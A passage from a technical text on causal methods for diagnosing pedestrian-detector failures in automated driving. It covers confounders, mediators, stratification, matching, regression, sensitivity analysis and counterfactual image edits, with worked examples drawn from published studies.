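| Confounder: influences the condition and the errors | Night, if people wear darker clothes then | Yes | The engineer blames clothing for misses that darkness causes |
| Mediator: lies on the path from the condition to the errors | Contrast between the pedestrian and the background | No, if the question is the whole effect | Part or all of the effect disappears |
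| Common effect: results from both the condition and the errors | Whether the car saved the recording | No | An association appears that has no causal basis, or a real one disappears |
| Irrelevant: has no connection to the condition, the errors or both | Day of the week, if it affects neither | Not necessary | Usually only a loss of data, since each comparison has fewer members |

An attribute that affects the errors but is unrelated to the condition is also irrelevant in this sense. Holding it fixed is optional, but doing so can make the estimate more precise.

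A single attribute can have two roles, so sorting attributes one by one is not enough when there are many. Pearl's back-door criterion gives a general rule for choosing which attributes to hold fixed. A set of attributes is sufficient if none of them is a direct or indirect effect of the condition, and if holding them fixed blocks every path to the errors that starts with an arrow into the condition. Fixing a confounder blocks the path that runs through it, but fixing a common effect opens a path that was otherwise blocked.

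In a small example from Neurohr, a third variable, V3, influences both the condition and the errors, so it looks like an ordinary confounder. But two other variables influence V3: V1, which also influences the condition, and V2, which also influences the errors. Holding V3 alone constant closes one false path but opens another, which runs from the condition through V1, V3 and V2 to the errors. The engineer therefore has to hold V1 or V2 constant as well. Once someone has drawn the causal graph, free programs such as DAGitty and DoWhy can find which sets of variables to hold constant.

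Common effects are easy to overlook because data is often selected on them before it reaches the engineer. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 pedestrians, 200 of them in rain, and the camera-based detector misses 10% in both rain and dry weather. To save storage, the cars keep a recording only if it is raining or if the radar found a pedestrian the detector missed. They keep all 200 rainy encounters, including 20 misses, and 80 dry ones, all of them misses. In the saved data, the miss rate is 10% in rain and 100% in dry weather, so rain appears to help detection.

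Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, studied the same problem in comparisons of error rates between groups of people. They show that when data selection is biased, group comparisons and independence tests are both unreliable without explicit assumptions about the selection. The engineer therefore needs to find out how the recordings were chosen and include that selection process in the graph.

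### Child pedestrians and image size

Suppose a detector misses children more often than adults. Children are shorter, so they cover fewer pixels, and small objects are harder to detect. This makes image size a mediator between being a child and being missed.

If the engineer fixes the distance and lets image size vary, they compare a child and an adult standing at the same spot. This measures the whole effect of being a child, which is usually what matters in a safety analysis because children on the road appear to the car at their natural size.

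If the engineer instead compares children and adults with equal image sizes, the comparison tests whether the detector has difficulty with children for reasons other than size, perhaps their proportions or movements. More training images of children may help if a gap in detection remains, and a higher-resolution camera may help if it disappears. Even if the gap disappears, the detector is not necessarily as safe for children as for adults.

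Fixing image size also makes the adults in the comparison farther away than the children, because image size depends on both height and distance. A 1.2-metre child at 20 metres appears as tall as a 1.8-metre adult at 30 metres. Other effects of distance, such as haze, may therefore cause some of the misses among adults. Fixing distance as well removes this problem, but leaves only unusually tall children and unusually short adults to compare.

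Even a very good detector may have a performance gap between children and adults. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model with the best possible predictions for every group will generally not perform equally well across groups, because their data differs. A small image contains less information, which training cannot restore. For SOTIF, the gap is still a functional insufficiency if it contributes to hazardous behaviour.

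### Traffic, occlusion and two sensors

The two-sensor model of Gansch and colleagues, in which all the probabilities are constructed, shows how much these choices affect the numbers. Each sensor has its own detection software, and a fusion step combines their results. The system nearly always finds an object that at least one sensor has found, and it misses 95% of those that both have missed.

Occlusion affects only the first sensor, and distance affects only the second. Object size affects both the first sensor and occlusion, since small objects are easier to hide. Traffic density affects both the second sensor and occlusion, since other vehicles block the view.

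Size and traffic density therefore confound the effect of occlusion, and the engineer has to hold both constant. The first sensor's output is a mediator, so the engineer must let it vary. Distance is not connected to occlusion in this graph and can be ignored.

The causal effect as a difference between two miss rates, the measure used for luminance, is the average causal effect. The relative causal effect is the ratio of the same two rates. For a condition X with value x and reference value r:

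relative causal effect = P(miss | do(X = x)) / P(miss | do(X = r))

The probability tables of the model give the following results for large occlusion compared with none. Miss rates are per 10,000 objects.

| | Observed | Set by intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Misses with no occlusion | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Misses with large occlusion | 5.8 | 3.7 |
| Difference | 5.1 | 2.8 (average causal effect) |
| Ratio | 7.8 | 3.95 (relative causal effect) |

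The observed ratio is about twice the causal one. Largely occluded objects are more often in dense traffic than objects overall (62% compared with 40%) and more often small (34% compared with 20%). Dense traffic and small size both make misses more likely, whether or not anything blocks the view.

The same error affects the expected benefit of a remedy. Neither measure accounts for how often a condition occurs, so Gansch and colleagues also divide the overall miss rate by the miss rate expected with the condition always at its reference value. For occlusion, this gives the factors mentioned above, 2.49 observed and 1.97 by intervention. A manufacturer relying on the observed rates would expect removing occlusion to eliminate 60% of all misses, but it would eliminate only 49%.

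When the candidate condition is traffic density, occlusion becomes a mediator. Dense traffic multiplies the miss rate by 9.64 compared with low traffic, and nothing confounds this effect because no arrow in the causal graph leads into traffic density. But traffic density affects the fused result through two paths, one through occlusion and the first sensor and the other through the second sensor alone.

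To measure the effect along one path, Gansch and colleagues set traffic density to two values at once. For the path through the second sensor, they set it to "high" for that sensor and "low" for occlusion. No car can encounter such a scene, but they can still calculate the effect because the graph has no hidden confounders and the two paths start with different arrows.

The path through the second sensor alone produces about 82% of the average causal effect, and the path through occlusion alone produces about 2%. The remaining 15% or so arises only when both paths are active. The system rarely misses an object unless both sensors do, so its miss rate is roughly the product of theirs. The occlusion path multiplies the system's miss rate by 1.19 and the second-sensor path multiplies it by 8.13, for a combined factor of about 9.7.

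An engineer who wants to make the system safer in dense traffic should therefore start with the second sensor. If that sensor worked as well in dense traffic as in low traffic, about 98% of the effect would disappear. Keeping occlusion at its low-traffic level would remove only about 18%, even though people would probably think of occlusion first.

### If the graph is wrong

All these results depend on the graph, and an expert can draw it wrongly. For instance, the two-sensor graph has no connection between distance and occlusion. In the KITTI data reported in *Occlusion for Free*, largely occluded pedestrians were farther away than fully visible ones, so a graph for that data would need that connection.

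A partial answer is to draw several graphs and check whether the conclusion holds under each. Suppose one expert leaves out the influence of size on occlusion and so holds only traffic density fixed. In the constructed model, this expert would get a ratio of about 5 for large occlusion. Another expert, who holds only size fixed, would get about 6. The correct ratio is 3.95. All three ratios are above 1, so the conclusion that occlusion causes misses does not depend on which graph is right, but the estimated size of the effect does.

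Data can also contradict a graph. Each missing arrow implies that two attributes are independent, either in general or once the engineer has fixed certain others. In the two-sensor graph, traffic density and object size should be unrelated. If objects in the recordings tend to be smaller in dense traffic, the graph needs another arrow or a common cause.

Real data rarely satisfies every independence condition a causal graph implies, so even a good graph will probably fail some of them. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (2023) proposes comparing the expert's graph with copies whose attribute names have been randomly shuffled. The copies have the same shape and imply the same number of independences. If the expert's graph contradicts the data about as often as the copies do, there is little reason to trust it.

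A graph can pass such tests and still be wrong. Koopmann and colleagues give an example in which an expert attributes heavy rain to the wrong causes, yet the model reproduces exactly how often heavy rain occurs. In this case, comparing the relationships between the variables reveals the mistake. Other mistakes can't be detected from the data, because graphs with arrows in different directions can imply the same independences. The direction then has to be determined from physics or the order of events.

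*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used an algorithm to learn causal graphs from data for 200 driving scenarios, then checked them with permutation and independence tests. Such tests can at best narrow the choice to a group of graphs with the same independences. The number of possible graphs also grows quickly, from 25 with three variables to 29,281 with five. This is one reason Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, had experts draw the graph and used data only to fill in the probabilities and find where the graph fitted badly.

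Their method looks for scenes that the graph does not explain. For each object, it calculates how unusual the outcome is compared with the training data, given the causes in the graph. It flags a scene if more than 5% of its objects are among the rarest 5%. Experts then look at the flagged scenes and either attribute them to chance or suggest a missing condition. If adding that condition to the graph reduces the number of flagged scenes, they consider keeping it.

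Adee applied the method to a car with four LiDAR sensors on its roof, driven mostly on European highways. In the first graph, weather affected the light and how wet the road was, both of these affected reflections, and reflections affected misses. Occlusion and truncation (a car partly outside the sensor's field of view) also affected misses. The graph did not include traffic density.

| Change to the graph | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' conclusion |
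|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.5% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflections | +7.8% | Rejected |
| Whether a vehicle is parked, stopped or moving affects misses | +29.0% | Rejected |
| Highway or urban road affects misses | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Truncation no longer affects misses | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

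The result for road type was inconclusive because the data contained 199,645 highway points and only 863 urban ones. Traffic density confounded the relationship between occlusion and misses, as it did in the constructed model. Correcting for it changed some miss rates considerably. For largely occluded cars 40 to 60 metres along the road and 30 to 40 metres to the side, the observed miss rate was 79% and the rate under intervention was 95%. If the limit were 80%, an engineer relying on the observed rate would have accepted the detector's performance in that area.

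In this case, ignoring the confounder made occlusion look less harmful than it was, but in the constructed model it made occlusion look more harmful. An engineer therefore cannot assume that observed rates are conservative. The exact figures deserve little weight because they describe one cell of a map in which many cells have no data.

The search also shows only an association, and more data would not change that. Fewer flagged scenes mean that traffic density helps to predict misses, but not that it causes them. Adee acknowledges that traffic may act through an unrecorded third variable, and that training and test data often come from the same places and times. The method's strength is that people look at the scenes. They suggested conditions for which the data had no labels, such as cars loaded on a trailer, which an algorithm that learns from recorded attributes could not have done.

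Other methods that avoid the graph rely on similar assumptions. *Differential Subgroup Discovery* (2026) searches for subgroups in which having the condition no longer depends on any other feature. A difference in outcomes within such a subgroup is causal if the features include every common cause of the condition and the outcome. If an important common cause was not recorded, the engineer has to change the condition in an experiment.

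### A template for the claim and its rivals

The engineer should fill in the template before running any tests, because a vague claim is easy to adjust afterwards to fit almost any result. The example uses the dark-clothing slice from BDD100K, with illustrative limits.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | Clothing darker than a stated brightness, labelled by hand |
| Reference value | Pale clothing on the same pedestrian in the same place and light |
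| Model version | Faster R-CNN with named weights, image resolution and confidence threshold |
| Error measure | Share of pedestrians missed |
| Population of scenes | Pedestrians within 40 metres on urban streets, by day and night in their usual proportions |
| Smallest effect that matters | 3 percentage points |
| Hold fixed | Time of day, street lighting, distance, occlusion |
| Leave free | Contrast between the pedestrian and the background |
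| Result that would refute the claim | A well-measured effect clearly below 3 percentage points |

Each rival explanation needs a prediction that differs from that of the claim.

| Rival explanation | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| Dark coats are more common at night, and darkness causes the misses | The gap disappears when the engineer compares pedestrians in the same light |
| CLIP labels clothing as dark when the image is dark or unclear | The gap disappears with labels assigned by hand |
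| The way recordings were selected links dark clothing to misses | The gap disappears in continuous recordings |
| Dark clothing causes misses only against a dark background | The gap remains against dark hedges and roads but not against pale walls |
| An unrecorded factor, such as the type of camera, causes the misses | The gap remains in recorded data but disappears when only the clothing changes |

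## Comparing like with like in data already recorded

An engineer can use existing recordings to test whether darkness rather than dark clothing causes the misses, by comparing people in dark coats only with people in pale coats who appear in the same light. Stratification does this by splitting the data into groups that share a value of an attribute. Matching pairs individual pedestrians, and regression estimates the influence of each attribute with a formula. All three methods save the expense of new recordings or simulations, but they can only remove the influence of recorded attributes.

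### Splitting the data into strata

In an invented example, two detectors process the same 1,200 pedestrians, and each misses 68 of the 500 in dark clothing and 44 of the 700 in pale clothing.

| | Dark clothing: missed | Pale clothing: missed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either detector, all pedestrians | 68 of 500 (13.6%) | 44 of 700 (6.3%) | 7.3 |
| Detector A, day | 8 of 200 (4%) | 24 of 600 (4%) | 0 |
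| Detector A, night | 60 of 300 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0 |
| Detector B, day | 26 of 200 (13%) | 36 of 600 (6%) | 7 |
| Detector B, night | 42 of 300 (14%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 6 |

For detector A, the gap vanishes within each stratum. It misses more people in dark coats overall only because 60% of people in dark coats appear at night, compared with 14% of people in pale coats. Detector B still has a gap within each stratum. Two-thirds of all the pedestrians appear by day and one-third at night, so the weighted average of its two gaps is 6.7 points, which is the causal effect of dark clothing if light is the only confounder.

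The number of strata grows quickly with the number of attributes. Five attributes with four levels each produce 1,024 strata, so 500 pedestrians in dark coats would leave more than half of them empty. Stratification therefore works best with one or two attributes that have few levels.

### Group gaps in pedestrian detection

Fairness researchers face the same problem when a detector performs worse on one group of people than on another. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested whether occlusion or time of day explained the gap in detection performance between pedestrians with lighter and darker skin in BDD100K. They kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators disagreed too often about smaller ones. This left 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin in the validation data.

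A detection counted as correct if its overlap score, or intersection over union (IoU), was above 0.75. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and annotated boxes divided by the area the two cover together. The table gives average precision, a summary of how many people a detector finds and how many of its boxes are correct.

| People compared | Detectors | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
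| All | Eight, trained on COCO | 67.1% | 55.9% | 11.2 |
| Without occluded people | The same eight | 74.6% | 62.1% | 12.5 |
| All | One, trained on BDD100K | 59.8% | 53.5% | 6.3 |
| Day only | The same one | 63.9% | 58.4% | 5.5 |
| Night only | The same one | 41.7% | 53.2% | −11.5 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that neither occlusion nor time of day explains the gap. The figures support this conclusion, since the gap grew slightly without occluded people and barely shrank in daylight. The gap reversed at night, but that result is based on only 15 people with darker skin.

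However, the gap itself is uncertain. By the study's own estimate, sampling error could shift a detector's result by 17 points for people with darker skin and 8 points for people with lighter skin. Confirming a true gap of 5 points would take about 4,000 people with darker skin and 12,000 with lighter skin. Testing eight detectors does not remove this uncertainty, because all eight processed the same 100 people.

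The gap also depends on the error measure. With a required overlap of 0.5, the eight detectors scored 92.0% and 91.4%, so they found both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less precisely around people with darker skin. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the 0.5 limit on a larger set of labelled people from the same dataset, 2,724 with lighter skin and 789 with darker skin. On average, its eight detectors missed 30.2% of the lighter-skinned group and 29.7% of the darker-skinned group.

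Li and colleagues found a much larger gap between children and adults. They hand-labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians in four datasets, only 591 of whom were children. They left out people who were heavily occluded or less than 50 pixels tall.

| | Children missed | Adults missed | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.9% | 23.8% | 20.1 |
| Day | 41.3% | 18.8% | 22.5 |
| Night | 63.2% | 37.7% | 25.5 |

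The gap is larger in both strata than in the data as a whole. The published rates imply that about 12% of the children appear at night, compared with 26% of the adults. Children therefore appear more often in daylight, where the detectors work better, and this hides part of their disadvantage. With the same mix of day and night for both groups, the gap would be about 23 points, so stratification can widen a gap as well as close it.

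Comparing like with like can also reveal an interaction, in which the effect of one condition depends on the value of another. The detectors' miss rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 points by day, but at night the rate was 3.4 points higher for women, so the overall gap of 1.2 points is a poor estimate for either time.

A gap can lose statistical significance without getting smaller. In rain, three of the eight detectors no longer missed significantly more children than adults, but the average gap was 21.6 percentage points, compared with 21.3 in dry weather. The miss rates for children in rain are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that the rain data included only about 20 children.

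Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they look small. As evidence, they show that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to have small bounding boxes. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing children with adults who appear the same size in the image.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, then repeated their comparisons on larger pedestrians only. On average, the detectors missed people with straight legs close together, which usually means standing still, 6.8 percentage points more often than people with bent or spread legs. Among pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, that gap was 6.7 points, and the gap between people seen from the side and those seen from behind grew from 6.3 to 7.7 points.

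Khoshkdahan and colleagues conclude that size has a negligible influence on these gaps. Their result makes size an unlikely explanation, but a single cut at 110 pixels still leaves a wide range of sizes in the upper group. Occlusion is a more plausible alternative. Hiding a lower-body joint raised the miss rate by 21 points on average, and people who stand still may be hidden behind parked cars more often than people who walk. The researchers had labels for every joint's visibility, so they could have compared miss rates across leg positions among people whose legs were fully visible.

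Restricting the data can also change what the comparison measures. In *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) tested a detector on FACET, which has 32,000 photographs with labels for skin tone. On the full dataset, the detector generally found people with lighter skin more reliably. When they kept only photographs in which every labelled person had the same skin tone, the detector did better on people with darker skin by every measure except its confidence in correct detections. Pathiraja and colleagues suspect that the mix of people in a photograph matters. But the restriction probably also removed many photographs of groups, so crowding and background may have changed too.

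### Regression with many attributes

Regression avoids empty strata by assuming a formula for how the attributes combine. A common choice for misses is logistic regression, where p is the probability of a miss:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × dark + b₂ × night + b₃ × distance + …

"Dark" and "night" are 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. A computer finds the coefficients b that fit the data best. The engineer uses the fitted formula to predict each pedestrian's miss probability twice, once with "dark" set to 1 and once with it set to 0, leaving the other attributes unchanged. The average difference between the two predictions estimates the causal effect in percentage points.

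The accuracy of the estimate depends on the formula. If distance matters only beyond 40 metres, a straight-line term for distance fits badly, and the estimated effect of clothing may include part of the effect of distance. The formula above also has no term for an interaction between clothing and night. The engineer can add one, but each extra term needs more data.

Machine learning can replace the fixed formula. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024), in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*, did this for pedestrians in nuScenes, using three camera-based and three LiDAR-based detectors. They first measured how strongly each attribute on its own was associated with misses. Then they trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict misses from all the attributes together. They ranked the attributes by their Shapley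 values, which divide each prediction among the attributes that contributed to it.

For the camera-based detectors, distance, apparent size and occlusion were at the top of both rankings. The rankings differed for PointPillars, one of the LiDAR-based detectors. Posture, speed and occlusion were each strongly associated with its misses but had little weight in the random forest, where the length of the pedestrian's bounding box ranked first.

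Wind direction relative to the car and the dew point also had a moderate influence in the forest for PointPillars. There is no obvious way for wind direction to make a laser-based detector miss a pedestrian. The weather values came from the nearest weather station and stayed constant throughout each scene, and the data had only 150 scenes. The forest may therefore have used the weather values to identify particular scenes.

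Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that equally accurate models can rely on different attributes, so the rankings are not necessarily causal. A ranking also doesn't measure the size of a causal effect. Posture and speed, for example, carry much of the same information, so a model can rely on either one. An engineer with a candidate condition should estimate the effect of that condition, using the causal graph to choose which other attributes to include, rather than infer the effect from a list of important features.

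### Matching pedestrians one by one

Matching does not require a formula for the errors. The 2023 method of Gannamaneni and colleagues uses six steps to check whether the attribute that separates two slices explains their difference in performance.

1. Choose two slices that differ in the attribute under test, and calculate the plain difference between their average scores.
2. Rescale every other numerical attribute so that its values run from 0 to 1.
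3. For each member of the smaller slice, find the member of the larger slice that is closest in these other attributes. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A member of the larger slice can serve as a partner more than once.
4. Discard every pair whose distance exceeds a cut-off, normally 0.2.
5. Subtract one partner's score from the other's in each remaining pair, and average the differences.
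6. Compare this matched difference with the plain one. If it is much smaller, the attribute under test probably does not explain the gap. If the two are similar, it is a likely cause.

The test data came from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that draws pedestrians from a catalogue of digital figures called pedestrian models. Gannamaneni and colleagues generated 7,394 images and trained DeepLabv3+, a network that assigns each pixel to a class such as "road" or "pedestrian". They then calculated an overlap score (IoU) for each pedestrian, this time from pixels instead of boxes. The analysis covered 24,424 pedestrians.

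They matched pedestrians on distance from the car, visible share of the body, number of pixels, bounding box area and horizontal position in the image. To check that these attributes were informative, they paired pedestrians from the whole dataset and measured how much the scores differed within pairs. The standard deviation was about 0.35 for random pairs. Matching on a single attribute reduced it by up to 13%, and adding more attributes reduced it further until the benefit levelled off.

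They then compared the two pedestrian models with the lowest average scores, 9 and 23, with the four that had the highest.

| Comparison | Plain difference in IoU | Matched difference in IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Model 4 minus model 9 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| Model 8 minus model 9 | 0.156 | 0.051 |
| Model 24 minus model 9 | 0.174 | 0.023 |
| Model 26 minus model 9 | 0.183 | −0.027 |
| Model 4 minus model 23 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
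| Model 8 minus model 23 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Model 24 minus model 23 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Model 26 minus model 23 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

Most of model 9's deficit disappears, while model 23's grows in every comparison, so Gannamaneni and colleagues consider only model 23 a likely weakness of the network. They suggest that more training images of model 23 could help, since it had only half as many as model 26. But model 8 had far fewer images than model 9 and still scored much better, so the number of images cannot fully explain the scores. The matched comparison does not show whether the network had too little training on model 23 or whether model 23's appearance is inherently difficult.

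Any pedestrians in the larger slice who are left unmatched form a residual set, in situations less typical of the smaller slice. This set can help in the search for the real cause of model 9's low scores.

| Slice divided | Matched against | Average IoU of those chosen as partners | Average IoU of the residual set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 4 | Model 9 | 0.412 | 0.599 |
| Model 24 | Model 9 | 0.426 | 0.604 |
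| Model 26 | Model 9 | 0.377 | 0.616 |
| Model 9 | Model 8 | 0.509 | 0.391 |

In situations like those of model 9, the good pedestrian models also score poorly. Model 9 scores better in situations like those of model 8. The matching divided the slices using only the attributes, not the scores, so the differences in score suggest that something in these attributes matters.

The next step is to compare the attributes of model 9's residual set with those of its chosen partners. If the residual pedestrians are much farther away, for example, distance becomes the new candidate condition. Gannamaneni and colleagues leave this step to the developer and do not name the cause.

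### Objections to the CARLA result

The analysis left out every pedestrian with an overlap score of zero. It therefore measures how well the network outlines pedestrians it has at least partly found, not how often it misses them, which matters most for a safety analysis. Suppose the network completely misses 20 of 100 pedestrians of one model and none of another, and scores 0.6 on all the rest. The mean scores for the two models are equal if the missed pedestrians are left out, but differ by 0.12 if they count as zero.

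Matching on pixel count and box area also removes any effect that acts through image size, which is a mediator because it depends on the figure's own build. If the simulator placed the figures at random, and each figure appeared as many separate pedestrians, then all of them should have appeared at similar distances and behind similar obstacles. The unmatched difference would then already be close to the causal effect, and matching might have removed mainly the effect of model 9's size. Repeating the analysis with matching only on distance, visibility and position would help to check this, although a figure's height can also affect how much of it is visible.

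The published results don't include confidence intervals or the number of pairs. The four matched differences for model 9 range from −0.027 to 0.051, which gives a rough idea of their variability. The highest is a third of the plain difference, so calling it negligible requires more evidence. An engineer could obtain an interval by using each matched partner only once, averaging the differences within each recorded sequence, and treating the sequences as independent units.

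All the images came from one map, so pedestrians may have appeared repeatedly against the same few backgrounds. The scores also seem to come from the images used for training. A network can do well on its training images and fail on new ones, so a safety analysis should use separate test data.

The experiment shows how the method works, but it is weak evidence about real detectors. The algorithm for real images that Gannamaneni and colleagues published in 2025 ends with a ranked list of slices and has no matching step. Adding one is possible, but errors in the CLIP labels would produce pairs that only appear alike.

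### Pairs that are too different, and pedestrians with no partner

A cut-off of 0.2 allows quite different pedestrians to form a pair. Gannamaneni and colleagues excluded pedestrians beyond a distance of 100, presumably in metres. If the remaining distances span most of that range, two pedestrians who are otherwise alike can be paired even when their distances from the car differ by almost 20 metres.

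Box area is an even coarser measure, because the analysis allowed boxes of up to 100,000 pixels. After rescaling by that range, boxes of 1,000 and 10,000 pixels differ by only 0.09, although the pedestrian in the larger box is much easier to see. Taking the logarithm of the area first would give such differences more weight.

Most pairs are probably more alike than the cut-off requires, but the engineer should check. The usual method is to take the difference between the two sides' averages for each attribute and divide it by the attribute's standard deviation. A common rule of thumb accepts values below 0.1. If the value for distance is too high, the engineer can lower the cut-off, give distance more weight, or require partners' distances to differ by at most, say, 3 metres. Repeating the analysis with several cut-offs also helps. If the matched difference keeps shrinking as the pairs become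 more alike, the remaining difference may also come from poor matches.

Stricter matching leaves more pedestrians unmatched. If 30% of the people in dark coats have no comparable person in a pale coat, the result applies only to the other 70%. The unmatched people may be the most important, such as those on unlit country roads. The engineer should report what share of the slice was matched and describe the rest.

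If the slices do not overlap at all, recorded data are not enough to answer the question. When everyone in a dark coat appears at night and everyone in a pale coat by day, there are no people in different coats under the same light to compare. Matching makes this obvious because it returns no pairs. A regression may still produce a number, but only by extrapolating to combinations that are not in the data.

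Some conditions are missing from the recordings. In the nuScenes data used by Kuznietsov and colleagues, precipitation never exceeded 3.4 mm per hour and visibility never fell below 6.3 km. Weather had little influence on the detectors within that range, but the data can't show how heavy rain or fog would affect them.

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

The engineer can calculate how strong an unrecorded, or hidden, confounder would have to be to produce the remaining gap by itself.

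Take detector B from the first table. With the same mix of day and night for both kinds of clothing, it misses 13.3% of pedestrians in dark coats and 6.7% of those in pale coats, a ratio of 2. Now suppose that clothing has no effect and that a hidden factor, such as a dirty lens, multiplies the miss rate by m. If the factor is present for a share p₁ of the people in dark coats and p₀ of those in pale coats, it produces this ratio:

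ratio = (1 + (m − 1) × p₁) / (1 + (m − 1) × p₀)

Setting the ratio to 2 and solving for m gives the strength the hidden factor needs.

| Share of pale coats with the hidden factor | Share of dark coats with the hidden factor | How much the factor must multiply the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 3 times |
| 10% | 60% | 3.5 times |
| 20% | 60% | 6 times |
| 10% | 30% | 11 times |
| 30% | 60% | No multiple is enough |

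To explain a ratio of 2, the hidden factor must at least double the miss rate and be at least twice as common among people in dark coats. If it barely meets one of these requirements, it must far exceed the other. If the two ratios are equal, each must be at least 2 + √(2 × 1), or about 3.4. Epidemiologists call this number the E-value. For any ratio R above 1, it is R + √(R × (R − 1)).

Whether 3.4 is reassuring depends on how strong the known confounders are. Night multiplies detector A's miss rate by 5, and 60% of the people in dark coats were recorded at night, compared with 14% of those in pale coats. The formula gives a ratio of about 2.2 for these figures, so a hidden factor as strong as night is for detector A could explain detector B's whole gap. The engineer should also calculate the E-value for the lower end of the confidence interval. If that end is 1.3, the E-value falls to 1.9,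 and a much weaker hidden factor would be enough to make the result compatible with no effect.

The calculation is simpler for average scores such as IoU. If a hidden factor lowers the score by a fixed amount, it creates a gap between two groups equal to that amount times the difference in how often the factor occurs in them. To produce the matched difference of 0.222 between pedestrian models 4 and 23, a factor that lowers the IoU by 0.4 would have to be about 55 percentage points more common with model 23. Such a factor is possible, since the recorded attributes did not include the background or the lighting, but an imbalance that large between two figures in the same simulated town would be surprising.

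## Editing images to change only the suspected condition

Matching compares different people, who may differ in ways nobody recorded, whereas image editing compares two versions of the same photograph. The engineer takes a photograph of a pedestrian in a pale coat, darkens the coat, and runs the detector on both versions. The two versions are a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that are alike except for the candidate condition. The street, the camera, the distance and any dirt on the lens stay the same, whether or not they are recorded in the metadata. This works only if the edit changes only the coat, and editing tools often change more than the engineer asked for.

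### The causal concept effect

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the quantity that such pairs estimate. For a concept C that an image either contains or lacks:

CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)]

Here I is the image, f(I) is the model's output, and E is the average over images. If f(I) is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, this is the average causal effect on the miss rate, the same measure as in the luminance example.

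A small experiment shows why correlation is a poor substitute for editing the images. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. TCAV, an explanation method based on correlation, gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible. But when the researchers recoloured each bar and changed nothing else, the network's answers stayed the same, so the causal concept effect of colour was zero.

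The definition assumes that someone can change one concept without changing the others. This is impossible when concepts exclude each other. For example, adding bright sunshine to a night scene means it is no longer a night scene.

The effect also depends on the editor. Images in traffic come from the real scene and the camera, but the editor changes the images in this experiment, so the result describes how the detector responds to dark coats as this editor draws them. Goyal and colleagues generated their pairs with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and generates new ones. They warn that such a model can learn the confounding in its training data and, for example, add cars when generating bicycles. Similarly, an editor trained mostly on images of dark coats at night may darken the street along with the coat.

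### The procedure

1. Choose images from inside and outside the slice without looking at the detector's results.
2. Remove the condition from the images inside the slice, and add it to the images outside.
3. Make a sham edit of each image by passing it through the same editor without the change under test.
4. Check every edit, still without looking at the detector's results. Discard the invalid ones and record how many there were.
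5. Run the unchanged detector, with the same weights, resolution and confidence threshold, on the original, the sham edit and the real edit.
6. Compare the results image by image and count the changes in each direction.

The first step matters because some detections lie so close to the confidence threshold that almost any change in the pixels can flip the result. If the engineer edits only images on which the detector failed, every flip turns a miss into a detection, so even an irrelevant edit appears to fix the failure.

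Editing in both directions helps separate the effect of the condition from that of editing artefacts. Suppose darkening pale coats raises the miss rate by 8 percentage points and lightening dark coats lowers it by 5. If the artefacts raise the miss rate equally in both cases, the effect of dark clothing is (8 + 5) / 2 = 6.5 points and the artefacts account for (8 − 5) / 2 = 1.5. If both edits raise the miss rate, the artefacts have a larger effect than the clothing. The calculation assumes that dark clothing has the same effect inside and outside the slice, which may be wrong if the slice contains more night scenes.

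The results should include the number of discarded edits. If most of the failed edits involve small or partly hidden pedestrians, the experiment has tested only large, fully visible ones.

### Fog, rain, snow and night

Fog is the easiest weather to add, because a formula describes it well. Each pixel becomes a mixture of its original colour J and the colour of the fog A, depending on the distance d to the object it shows:

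new colour = t × J + (1 − t) × A, with t = e^(−βd)

With β = 0.03 per metre, a pedestrian 20 metres away keeps 55% of their contrast, and one 60 metres away keeps 17%. This corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres, so the engineer knows how dense the fog is and can vary it in steps. The formula requires the distance of every pixel, but general-purpose image libraries often add fog without using distance. They whiten the whole image evenly, so the nearest car fades as much as the farthest building. Misses on these images show that the detector needs contrast, but they don't establish that fog triggers the failure.

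*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) compared two such libraries with four generative editors, which change an image according to a written instruction. Each method added fog, rain, snow and night to the same 40 clear-day road images. Three vision-language models, which process both images and text, judged each result and accepted an edit only if the condition looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged. The best generative editor, Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus, had an acceptance rate of 0.948, compared with 0.263 for the best library, imgaug. The models also rated real photographs of each condition, but only on whether the condition looked real.

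| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.992 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 1.000 |
| Qwen Image Edit Plus | 0.975 | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.958 |
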